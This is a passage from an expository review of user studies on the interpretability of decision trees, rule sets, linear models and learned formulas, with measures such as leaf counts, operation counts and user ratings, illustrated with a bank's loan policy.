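Analysts can choose the weights to reflect their priorities. If wₗ is the share of cases that reach leaf l, a tree scores well when most cases reach a leaf near the top. With these weights, the correlation for c₂ rose to 0.94. For the loan tree, where half of the applicants satisfy each condition, independently of the other conditions, c₁ becomes the average number of tests per applicant, 2.625. CREP uses the same calculation to weight rules by how often they apply. The bank could also give larger weights to refusals, which its staff have to explain.

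Neither measure predicted opinions better than the number of leaves, which had a correlation of 0.97 with them. Piltaver and colleagues also calculated the correlations on the same 11 trees that they used to argue for the measures, so there is no independent test. The results about question depth support the new measures more strongly, because people who use a tree follow paths through it rather than looking at the whole tree, as raters do. Piltaver and colleagues' advice to put the most common and important cases at the top is plausible for the same reason, although they inferred it from the times and didn't test it separately. Nobody has yet checked whether the weighted c₂ predicts the time that clerks need for a realistic mix of cases.

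### Size against display

In the compare task, respondents compared two trees side by side on a scale from −3 to 3. Zero meant no difference. A 1 meant that one tree was slightly more comprehensible, though questions about the other would be no harder. A 2 meant that questions about the other tree would be harder or take longer, and a 3 meant that they would be much harder. Negative numbers meant the same with the trees reversed. The standard drawings came from the data-mining program Orange. The plain-text version and a simpler drawing without colour came from Weka, another data-mining program.

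| Version that people preferred | Alternative | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn by Orange | The same tree in plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names for features and classes | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Drawn by Orange | Drawn by Weka | 1.1 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Branches in random order | 0.56 |

More than 90% of respondents found the tree with 4 leaves more comprehensible than the one with 10, which agrees with the ratings. But replacing the drawing with plain text made a slightly bigger difference, even though the text described the same tree. The result for names supports Freitas's objection that counting a model's parts captures syntax and ignores meaning, because renaming a feature doesn't change the count either.

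Counting leaves is therefore a good guide to which of several small trees people will find clearer, provided the trees have the same format, display and quality of labels. If the bank compared a four-leaf tree printed as plain text with a ten-leaf tree drawn in colour, it could easily pick the wrong one by counting leaves.

The two largest numbers in the table each come from a single pair, so they don't show that display generally matters more than size. If Piltaver and colleagues had compared 4 leaves with 40, size would probably have mattered more than display, and if they had compared 6 leaves with 7, it might have made almost no difference. Before this task, respondents had also spent most of an hour with Orange's drawings, which Piltaver and colleagues admit may have biased people towards them.

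Some averages close to zero hide strong opinions. When respondents compared a nine-leaf tree that used three-way tests with its two-way version, 42% saw little or no difference. The rest had clear preferences but split evenly between the two trees, so a bank that chose its tree by the average would be ignoring a disagreement among its staff. Depth divided respondents less. For two nine-leaf trees, one with a depth of 2 and the other with a depth of 4, the average preference was only 0.15, and the few people with more than a slight preference were again split.

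Deeper trees got worse ratings in the rating task, but they usually also had more leaves. When the number of leaves was fixed, depth had no consistent effect on opinions. This is compatible with the strong effect of question depth, because a reader may never have to follow the longest path.

This experiment's evidence about the effect of display consists only of opinions, because Piltaver and colleagues used one drawing style for all the timed tasks. Yuan and colleagues' results make it more plausible that display also affects performance, since their readers answered questions up to 19 seconds faster when the conditions of identical rules were lined up. Piltaver and colleagues name tree layout as the display property that most needs a test with recorded times and errors, and they recommend including people whose languages are not read from left to right.

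## Complexity and the ability to follow a model

None of the trees in Piltaver and colleagues' experiment had more than 11 leaves, and people rarely made mistakes when classifying animals with them. The head of lending therefore can't tell from the experiment how large a tree could get before her staff started making mistakes, or whether they would find a formula easier to use than a tree. Three later projects, each with at least 900 participants, made models more complex and tested how well people could still use them.

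### Counting operations

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) compares different types of model by counting the operations a computer performs when it runs each model on one case. The count is meant to represent the work a person would do to follow the same steps by hand.

At each test in a tree, the computer performs three operations. It looks up the node, checks whether the node is a leaf, and makes the comparison. At the leaf, it does only the first two, so a case that reaches a leaf at depth d takes 3d + 2 operations. In Slack and colleagues' example, a leaf at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32.

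In the seven-leaf loan tree, an applicant with a steady job and no missed payments reaches a leaf after two tests, which takes 8 operations. Reaching one of the deepest leaves, at depth 4, takes 14. The earlier example's average of 2.625 tests per applicant comes to about 9.9 operations.

Now suppose a rival linear model uses the same four features. One can count its operations in the same way:

- 4 look-ups, one for each feature
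- 4 multiplications by the weights
- 4 additions, three to combine the products and one for the constant
- 1 comparison with zero

That makes 13 operations, or 3p + 1 for p features. The number is the same for every applicant because a formula has no branches to skip. By this count, the tree takes less work on average but slightly more for applicants who reach its deepest leaves.

Counting leaves can't compare a tree with a linear model, because a linear model has no leaves. But every model performs operations to get from an input to an output, so one can count operations for any type of model. The loan tree has 2,047 leaves but no path longer than 20 tests, so it never takes more than 62 operations, about as many as the 61 that a linear model with 20 features always takes. The count doesn't measure how much work it takes to read a whole tree, so Slack and colleagues claim only to measure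 "local" interpretability, which concerns one input and small changes to it.

The operation count also depends on how somebody lays out the work. In their logistic regression worksheet, Slack and colleagues told people to convert the total into 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. That happens exactly when the total is at least zero, so the conversion adds four operations (a change of sign, a power, an addition and a division) that can't affect the answer. In an unweighted count, multiplying 147 by −0.26 also counts as no more work than seeing which of two branches to take.

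*Agentic-imodels* (2026), which describes an automated search for interpretability tools, still uses the idea in a test of whether a model can be evaluated in at most N operations.

### Running models by hand

Slack and colleagues then recruited 1,000 people online and gave each of them, in random order, a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. People saw the tree as a drawing, but for the other two models they filled in a worksheet, one multiplication at a time. The features had names like "a" and "b" and the data were artificial, so nobody could answer from general knowledge.

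Participants first worked out the model's output for one input, then answered a "what if" question in which one feature had a slightly different value. For the second question, they could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for new ones. The correct answer was yes half of the time, so someone who guessed would have a 50% chance of getting each question right and a 25% chance of getting both right. The results below are for the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had really tried.

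| Model | Output correct | "What if" correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People did significantly better with trees than with either of the other models. They also answered "what if" questions better for logistic regression than for the network, and Slack and colleagues could not distinguish their answers about the network from guesses. But the difference between logistic regression and the network was not significant for the first question. Many people could apparently complete the network's worksheet correctly without learning how the network would respond to a change, so a simulation task with a good worksheet may test little more than arithmetic.

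The number of operations predicted how long people took better than it predicted their accuracy. People took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but there was no clear trend within the other two model types.

This result supports the measure less than it first appears to. For trees, the count is 3d + 2, which depends only on the depth d, so the result confirms that deep leaves are harder to reach, as Piltaver and colleagues had already found by measuring time. The measure's advantage is that it can compare different types of model, but the counts for logistic regressions and networks did not overlap. If people do worse with networks, the cause could therefore be the number of operations or something else about networks. The same problem affects Slack and colleagues' suggestion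 that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations, because only networks were that large.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

A designer also can't learn from a count of operations what to simplify first. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, studied this question for decision sets, which are collections of rules that apply independently, so their order doesn't matter. The rules described which foods or medicines suited various aliens, again to keep people from using what they already knew.

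Lage and colleagues varied the size of the rule set, meaning the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). They also varied how often the features of the case appeared in the rules. Finally, they added "cognitive chunks", which are combinations of conditions that can recur throughout the rules. In a loan policy, for example, the chunk "steady job and no missed payments" could be written out in full each time, or defined once as "reliable payer" and then referred to by that name.

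Participants worked out the recommendation for a given alien, checked a suggested recommendation, or decided whether replacing one feature would affect a recommendation's correctness. The table shows how much each addition increased response time on average, counting only correct answers.

| Addition | Medicine rules | Food rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
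| One more chunk | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the case's features | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

Going from 2 rules to 10 added about 9 seconds, and going from one chunk to five added about 24. After a correction for the number of tests, chunks had a significant effect for both sets of rules, but repetition had no significant effect for either. The table of results shows significant effects of size only for the medicine rules, although the paper's text gives the food rules instead. Designers of algorithms for decision sets have tried hard to reduce overlap between rules, but the results for repetition suggest that this helps readers least.

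People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions than when a defined name stood for a chunk of conditions. These readers were new to the names and had to look up what they meant, so the result may not count against Miller's idea that grouping items into chunks makes them easier to handle. A loan officer who already thinks in terms of reliable payers might well benefit from the name, and Lage and colleagues recommend testing familiar concepts.

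None of the three kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so complexity probably slowed people down more than it caused mistakes. They also analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. This probably excluded the people who would have made the most mistakes with complex rules.

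The kind of task had a much larger effect on errors. In the experiments on size, questions about replacing a feature took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simple simulation, and the odds of answering them correctly were about a quarter as high for the medicine rules and a fifth as high for the food rules.

Lage and colleagues report that the order of the three kinds of complexity was the same for all three tasks, and conclude that researchers could use the easier simulation task in place of the harder ones. The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Their analysis estimated one average effect for each kind of complexity across the tasks and did not test whether the effects differed between tasks. The tasks were also similar, since each requires working out what the rules recommend.

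### A parallel from reading programs

A decision tree is a small computer program made of nested if-statements, so research on how people read code is relevant. Some measures of code are also equivalent to measures of trees. For example, cyclomatic complexity, which dates from 1976, counts the independent paths through a program. For a tree with two-way tests, this is the number of leaves.

Researchers who study code, like those who study models, use many measures of comprehension and do not know which to trust. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 of these measures with the judgement of experts. Five professional software engineers ranked eight short pieces of Java code by how hard they were to understand. They did so in three rounds, reading each other's anonymous reasons between rounds and revising their rankings. They contradicted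 each other on 13 of the 28 possible pairs of pieces in the first round and on 4 in the last. Separately, 44 students answered questions about the same code.

Arvan and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation. If there are no ties, this is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The best measure was the time students took to work out the program's output for a given input. Its correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.86, which corresponds to agreement on 26 of the 28 pairs.

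| What the students did | Measure | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out the output | Time | 0.86 |
| Described what the code does | Time | 0.71 |
| Rated the difficulty of the task | Rating | 0.64 |
| Rated the difficulty of the code | Rating | 0.50 |
| Answered a question about syntax | Time | −0.21 |
| Answered a question about syntax | Accuracy | −0.37 |

The last two rows are about how to choose test questions. They are not evidence against counting leaves or rules, because Arvan and colleagues did not compute any property of the code and kept its size almost constant by choosing only pieces of 18 to 22 lines. The syntax questions asked students about the code's structure, for example whether a particular name appeared in a condition. Similarly, if the head of lending asked her clerks whether the tree mentions income, a correct answer would show only that they could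 find a word.

Among models, trees and rules are the most like programs. Working out a program's output is the same task as simulating a model, and in both cases the reader follows conditions to a result. Unlike trees, though, programs can have loops and variables that change as the program runs. A program also has a purpose that a reader can guess, often from the names its author chose, and Arvan and colleagues left those names in. A threshold chosen by a learning algorithm may have no purpose. In a neural network, each step is trivial but none has an obvious meaning.

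The 0.86 also calls for some caution, because it rests on eight pieces of code and the reference ranking is itself an opinion, although a carefully considered one. Still, time on a simulation task also responded most clearly to complexity in the experiments with trees and rules. It is probably the best single measure for the head of lending to record if she wants to know how hard a policy is to follow.

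### Following a model and using it well

Her clerks also have to decide when to accept the model's answer. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a model that is easier to follow helps with this. Their participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The simpler version used two features:

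price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some people saw the model's weights, others saw only its predictions, and another group had no model. The main comparison used apartments for which both versions predicted the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, so everyone with a model received the same advice and only the model's presentation differed.

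In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people looked at ten ordinary apartments and then two strange ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for the ordinary apartments, which can be compared with an average price of about $1.2 million:

| Model shown | Error in guessing its prediction | Distance of own estimate from its prediction |
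|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible weights | $132,000 | $155,000 |
| Eight features, visible weights | $261,000 | $164,000 |
| Two features, hidden weights | $206,000 | $144,000 |
| Eight features, hidden weights | $239,000 | $151,000 |

People were much better at guessing the two-feature model's predictions when they could see its weights. Seeing the eight-feature model's weights did not help, and the group that saw them guessed worst of all. This is unsurprising, because each apartment takes 6 operations with the two-feature formula (two look-ups, two multiplications, an addition and a subtraction) and 24 with the eight-feature formula. Showing people a model is therefore not enough to let them follow it, and showing them a long formula may make their guesses worse.

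For ordinary apartments, people who had a model missed the true price by $232,000 to $248,000 on average, compared with $331,000 for people without one. The model's own error was smaller still, so people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its predictions. But their estimates were no closer to the predictions of the two-feature model with visible weights than to those of the eight-feature model with hidden weights. Seeing the weights seems to have moved estimates slightly further from the model's predictions, by about $12,000 when averaged over the two-feature and eight-feature models.

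Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wondered whether a different measure would reveal a benefit. In their third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the weight of advice,

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and changes the estimate to $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Weight of advice also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

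One of the strange apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula prices it at $1,516,000, far too much, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom however small the apartment is. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though one might expect seeing it to help them spot the problem. A second experiment, with 750 people and all prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

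The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which people had already looked at each apartment and priced it themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment, and that people who had correctly guessed the model's high price found it hard to move away from their guess. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, they removed the guessing step and warned half of the participants that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights priced the apartment at $1.43 million on average, and people who didn't see them priced it at $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

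The guessing step can't explain the difference without a warning, since there was no guessing step in that case. Distraction is more likely, although the researchers did not record what people looked at. They also counted a lower price as a sign that someone had noticed the mistake, so the results do not show whether anyone understood why the model was wrong.

All the participants were lay people who saw each apartment briefly. The researchers, by contrast, could see from the visible weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the strange apartments to exploit this. An auditor at the bank with a day to study a short formula might find its faults in the same way, but a clerk with a queue of applicants misses them. For the clerks, the bank would probably gain more by having them write down their own decisions first, or by flagging unusual applications, than by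 removing features from the model.

People's preferences also do not determine which task to simplify for. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reduced equations for financial decisions step by step to rules, scorecards and simple tallies. Its 36 respondents found the simpler forms easier, but their preferred form for practical use varied by profession. The bank may end up giving its clerks a scorecard and its auditors the original equation.

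## Understanding a model and finding it convincing

If a loan clerk says that a decision tree isn't understandable, the head of lending can't tell from that answer what is wrong. The clerk may have got lost among the branches, or may have followed every branch but objected because the tree contradicts what lenders know about borrowers or gives no reason that a customer would accept.

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate these complaints to three aspects of interpretability, which they illustrate with the weather. Syntactic interpretability is whether people can understand what the model states and apply it. A model that predicts rising temperatures on odd-numbered days and falling temperatures on even-numbered days is easy to apply, but it has low epistemic interpretability because it doesn't agree with what people know about the weather. Pragmatic interpretability is whether the model serves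 its purpose. The prediction that tomorrow will be about as warm as today is easy to apply and fits experience, but wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted a forecast explained.

Bibal and Frénay use "interpretability" only for the first of these and have separate names for the other two. The two accounts otherwise largely agree, so the disagreement is mostly about words. With the wider usage, though, a researcher who finds that people prefer longer rules can easily make the mistake of reporting that longer rules are "more interpretable" without having tested whether anyone can apply them.

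Fürnkranz and colleagues avoid this by defining plausibility separately from comprehensibility, which they measure by the mistakes people make. One model is more plausible than another if a user is more likely to accept it. For example, people rated an algorithm's rules about which cities have a high quality of living. They gave high ratings to the rule "many events take place" and low ratings to a rule about the number of music records made and companies based in the city, even though both rules are easy to apply and neither contradicts anything people know.

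### Do people prefer shorter rules?

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five experiments on a crowdsourcing platform to find out whether short rules are more plausible. In total, 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada gave 2,958 judgements. The rules covered four subjects that most people know something about, but not enough to check a rule, so participants had to rely on common sense.

The first experiment used 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that applied to about the same number of cases. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the long rule required broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Participants stated a strong preference, a weak preference or no preference between the two rules. The table shows Kendall's correlation between the difference in length and the preference.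 A positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents in different countries | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of living in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

People did not prefer shorter rules on any subject. They preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and both correlations were statistically significant, but the evidence for this preference is weaker. There were only ten pairs of mushroom rules, so a few unusual rules could account for much of the 0.37 correlation. The analysis also treated every judgement as independent, although many participants judged several pairs.

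The result doesn't contradict that of Piltaver and colleagues, whose respondents rated trees with fewer leaves as easier to understand. Those respondents rated whole trees, whereas these participants judged how believable a single rule was.

### Why a longer rule can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues consider the conjunction fallacy as one explanation. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it with a description of a woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. When asked which is more probable, 85% of people chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. But the extra detail makes it resemble Linda more, and people seem to judge probability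 by resemblance.

The parallel with rules is imperfect because the extra detail in the Linda problem is part of what the statement claims, while in a rule it is part of the condition. "Applicants with a steady job and no missed payments will repay" covers fewer people than "applicants with a steady job will repay", but it may well be right about a larger share of them, so someone who finds the longer rule more believable is not necessarily mistaken.

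The word "and" can lead participants to think, mistakenly, that a longer rule applies to more people. "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not only the people who belong to both. A participant who reads a rule this way will think that each extra condition widens it.

The second experiment tested this by adding questions to the entry quiz that only people who read "and" in the logical sense could answer. For cities, the preference for longer rules disappeared, as the correlation fell from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.28, which could easily be chance. With the new questions, the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may have been more careful in other ways too.

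This experiment also casts doubt on an assumption in both accounts of interpretability, that people must understand a model before they can accept it. Some participants in the first experiment probably found the longer rules convincing partly because they had misread them. A clerk's approval of a policy therefore doesn't prove that the clerk has understood it.

Relevance may explain more of the preference. In the fourth experiment, other participants rated how relevant individual features and conditions were. For cities, the correlation between a rule's plausibility and the rating of its most relevant condition was 0.31. One condition that seems relevant may be enough to make a rule convincing, and a longer rule has more chances to include one. This effect did not appear for traffic accidents. The fifth experiment tested whether people favour rules that mention well-known things and found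 no significant effect. It used links between Wikipedia articles to estimate how well known things were.

A rule also seems more convincing when its conditions are related. In earlier work by the same group, people readily accepted a rule that a city has a high quality of living if it is a European Capital of Culture and the home of many book publishers. They found the rule less plausible when it mentioned newly founded airlines instead of publishers, even though it was not longer. The group later changed a rule-learning algorithm to favour related conditions, without significantly reducing its accuracy.

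Statistics can also persuade people for poor reasons. In the third experiment, participants saw how many films each rule applied to and how often it was right. Their preferences correlated with the percentage of correct predictions (0.24) but not with the number of films (−0.08). In one pair, the first rule was right about 518 of 995 films, or 52%, and the second about 29 of 55, or 53%. The second rule's advantage is meaningless because a percentage based on 55 films has a margin of error of about 13 points. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so a bank that prints only the percentage beside each rule will make its longer rules look better than they are.

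### What experts accept

None of the crowd workers had to use the rules they judged. People who know a subject have more to compare a model with, and this seems to have mattered in Allahyari and Lavesson's 2011 experiment. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the students found larger models more understandable for data about labour agreements, a subject they were expected to know, and smaller models more understandable for data about contact lenses, which they knew little about. Later authors who cited the experiment for opposite conclusions about size were therefore each half right. Fürnkranz and colleagues also report a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. The experts preferred explanations that gave a weight to every feature and sorted the features into those for and against the diagnosis.

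In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) describe a project on screening for early dementia. Their program learned rules from patients' answers to simple questions about the date, their surroundings and an address they had to remember. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, did not know the date and could not name a nearby street. The rule is short and anyone can apply it, but it makes no sense to a neurologist, because it treats two signs of dementia as signs of health.

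Pazzani and colleagues then restricted the program so that a wrong answer could count only as a sign of impairment. Over 50 trials, the restricted program classified 90.7% of new patients correctly and the original program 90.6%. The original lists of rules had 4.65 tests on average, of which 2.13 violated this restriction, while the restricted lists had 4.30 tests on average.

In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2018), the online edition of a 2001 study, medical experts saw both kinds of rules, for dementia and for the risk of intellectual disability. On average, they were more willing to use the rules that agreed with medical knowledge. If the two kinds were as close in length as in the earlier trials, length can explain little of this preference, and it is more likely that the experts were less willing to use the other rules because those rules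 conflicted with what they knew.

The experts' objection was also useful because accuracy would hardly have exposed the problem. When Pazzani and colleagues reversed every restriction, so that the program had to treat signs of dementia as signs of health, it still classified 88.1% of patients correctly. A learning program chooses the last tests in a rule using only the few patients who meet the earlier conditions, so some of those tests reflect chance. But a conflict with experts' knowledge doesn't prove a rule is wrong, as the asthma rule shows.

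A model can be so simple that it conflicts with what experts believe. If the three-node medical tree tested only for fever, any doctor could apply it, but few would base a diagnosis on it, because they know that many illnesses cause fever.

In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians raised the related objection that an explanation could be easy to follow and still mislead. They were reviewing ways to explain a system that helps staff adjust ventilators, and they unanimously wanted to leave out a rule-based version. They feared that it would make the system look simpler than it was and give users "false security". The rules only approximated the system, so less experienced colleagues could have learned unvalidated medical rules from them.

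Experts can also understand every rule in a set but accept only some of them. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, medical experts found seven learned rules easy to interpret, but considered only six reasonable and useful, and thought some of those six were slightly too general.

### When ratings and performance disagree

An expert can compare a rule with medical knowledge, but the version users say they like may have little to do with how well they work with it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with pictures of food. In the main condition, 65 people judged whether the share of fat in each of 24 plates was above a given level, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, the AI explained its advice by listing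 the main ingredients it had recognised, and for the other half by showing four plates it had identified as similar.

| | List of ingredients | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 63% | 37% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct answers when the advice was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct answers when the advice was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but were much better at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two, so people's opinions conflicted with their performance only when the AI's advice was wrong. A bank has people check a model's decisions to catch such errors.

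Buçinca and colleagues asked another 183 people to do a simulation task, predicting the AI's decision instead of making their own. Of these, 62% preferred the similar plates, and accuracy was 64% with either kind of explanation. The simulation task thus gave the opposite result for preference and did not show the difference in performance. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the ingredient lists took more effort to use, which people making their own decisions may have skipped by just following the advice. People predicting the AI's decision did not have that option. The study did not test this explanation directly, but it gives the head of lending a reason not to rely on opinions that her clerks form during a simulation exercise. She should ask them again once they have used the model on realistic applications.

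Averages can't show whether the people who liked an explanation were the ones it failed to help. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared ratings with answers more directly. They tested 32 students with five ways of explaining a neural network's decisions about film reviews and people's incomes. In one task, students saw a case with the network's decision and an explanation, then predicted the decision for a slightly altered version of the case. They also rated from 1 to 7 how well the explanation showed why the network made its decision.

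Students who gave higher ratings were not clearly more likely to predict correctly. For reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 ran from 2.9 percentage points fewer correct answers to 5.2 points more. For incomes, it ran from 2.6 points fewer to 5.3 more. Hase and Bansal point out that this doesn't rule out a link. A gain of 5 points per step would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, so their data are compatible with anything from no link to quite a useful one.

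The results for individual methods are mixed too. For incomes, the method with the highest average rating also improved predictions the most, by 11 percentage points. This method, LIME, estimates how much each feature contributed to a decision. A combination of four methods had the second-highest rating but improved predictions by only 0.3 points.

Both studies tested explanations of single decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about whole trees or lists of rules. In Piltaver and colleagues' experiment, opinions about trees agreed fairly well with response times, so these opinions may be more informative, at least about speed.

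### Acceptance as a goal in itself

Acceptance arguably matters whether or not it predicts performance. A clear and accurate set of screening rules helps no patients if neurologists refuse to use it, and the simplest way to find out whether they would use it is to ask them, as the study of medical experts did. Buçinca and colleagues also consider trust and preference worth measuring, as long as these measures are used alongside performance measures and don't replace them.

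The reply is right about deciding whether to introduce a model, but it is not a reason to treat acceptance as a sign of understanding or to maximize it. People can accept a rule because they misread "and" or saw a percentage based on 55 films. Buçinca and colleagues cite a more worrying result by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, whose participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when a misleading explanation concealed the bias as when a truthful one revealed it. A bank that chose the explanations its staff trusted most could end up with ones that hide the model's faults.

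It would be more useful to know whether people accept good rules more readily than bad ones. The head of lending could mix in some rules she knows fail on new applications and ask her clerks which rules in the mix they would use. If they accept the bad rules as often as the good ones, she can learn little about a rule's quality from their approval. If they reject a rule that has worked on new applications and that they can apply without mistakes, she should ask them why, because they may know something about borrowers that is missing from the data.

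## Predicting users' judgements with formulas and language models

People can't judge every model a learning algorithm tries, so Bibal and Frénay wanted researchers to turn the results of user tests into quantities that an algorithm can optimize. Researchers have since tried to do this with surrogate users, which are fitted formulas or language models that predict people's answers. Piltaver and colleagues had a similar aim for their depth-based tree measures, but they designed the measures by hand and only then compared them with people's ratings.

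### A formula learned from survey answers

In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) first collected people's answers and then fitted a measure to them. For models, they generated 1,000 random mathematical formulas from up to four variables, some constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines.

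Each respondent to their online survey answered eight multiple-choice questions. Four were simulation tasks, such as choosing the number closest to the value of (5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14) for given inputs. The other four were about how a formula behaves when one variable changes, for example whether its value stays within bounds. Respondents also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The survey was shared with university departments, on a mathematics forum on Reddit, and on Twitter, and 334 people gave 2,672 answers.

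That is fewer than three answers per formula, so Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas that had the same values for four counts:

- ℓ, the size, which is the number of variables, constants and operations
- n_o, the number of operations
- n_nao, the number of operations that are not arithmetic, such as sines
- n_naoc, the number of times one such operation is applied directly to the result of another

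They dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73. Each group's score is its share of correct answers multiplied by its average confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If 15 of 20 answers are correct and the average confidence is 3 out of 4, the score is 0.75 × 2/3, or 50%. A linear model fitted to the 73 scores gave

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n_o − 3.4n_nao − 4.5n_naoc.

Adding a constant to a formula introduces two new parts, the constant and the addition operation, and so lowers the score by 0.9 points. Putting a sine inside another sine lowers it by 8.6 points, as much as nine or ten such additions. A shorter formula can therefore get a worse score. For example, sin(cos x) scores 3.6 points lower than sin x + cos x, even though it has three parts rather than five.

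The fitted formula explains about half of the variation in the scores (R² was 0.51 on the data used for fitting and 0.55 on groups left out), and its average error is 26%. Because the score averages correctness and confidence separately, a group in which the confident respondents were right can get the same score as one in which they were wrong.

For a bank, the fitted formula adds little to counting a model's parts. A credit-scoring model that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division has 2n + 1 parts if it has n operations, so the formula gives it an interpretability score of 78.9 − 0.9n. This ranks such models exactly as counting their parts does. The two rankings can differ only when a model contains functions like sines or logarithms.

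Virgolin and colleagues then used the fitted formula in genetic programming, a search that repeatedly alters and recombines a population of formulas and keeps those with the best trade-offs between two objectives. The objectives were low error and either a high score from the fitted formula or a small size. Over 13 data sets, searches with the fitted formula found models that were as accurate as those found with size, or significantly more accurate, at the same level of trade-off. Virgolin and colleagues call the resulting models "arguably more interpretable", but this is their own judgement, not a result from new readers.

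A test with new readers would have been useful because the search could produce kinds of formulas that were not in the survey. It could use exponentials and logarithms, which none of the survey's formulas contained, and build formulas of up to 100 parts. A search is also more likely to select models that its objective scores too highly, so errors that cancel out in a random sample can accumulate in the selected models.

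### Questioning the user during the search

One remedy is to ask users about the models that the search is considering. *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2021) does this with a system called ML-PIE. While the search runs, the user sees two formulas at a time and clicks on the one they find more interpretable. A small neural network learns from the clicks to score formulas, and the search uses its scores as the second objective.

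The network's inputs are six counts for each formula, the earlier four plus the number of constants and the number of different variables. Before the first click, ML-PIE trains it to imitate the 2020 formula on 100 random examples, so that its initial scores aren't arbitrary. To use the clicks well, ML-PIE scores each formula ten times with random parts of the network switched off, and picks the formulas whose ten scores differ most for the user to judge. A run takes about ten minutes.

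The users were 61 engineering students, who completed 49 runs on Boston house prices and 45 on German credit data. After each run, they compared formulas from their own run with about equally accurate ones from searches that had used size or the 2020 formula, without knowing which were which.

For fairly simple formulas, the students had no clear preference. For more complex ones on the housing data, they preferred their own models to those found by size by about 20%, and to those found with the 2020 formula by almost 15%. On the credit data, they preferred their own models to those found with the 2020 formula by about 10%, but preferred the models found by size to their own by about 7%. Virgolin and colleagues explain that even the more complex credit models used only arithmetic, so keeping them small was enough. This fits the calculation above, where the 2020 formula and size agree on purely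 arithmetic models.

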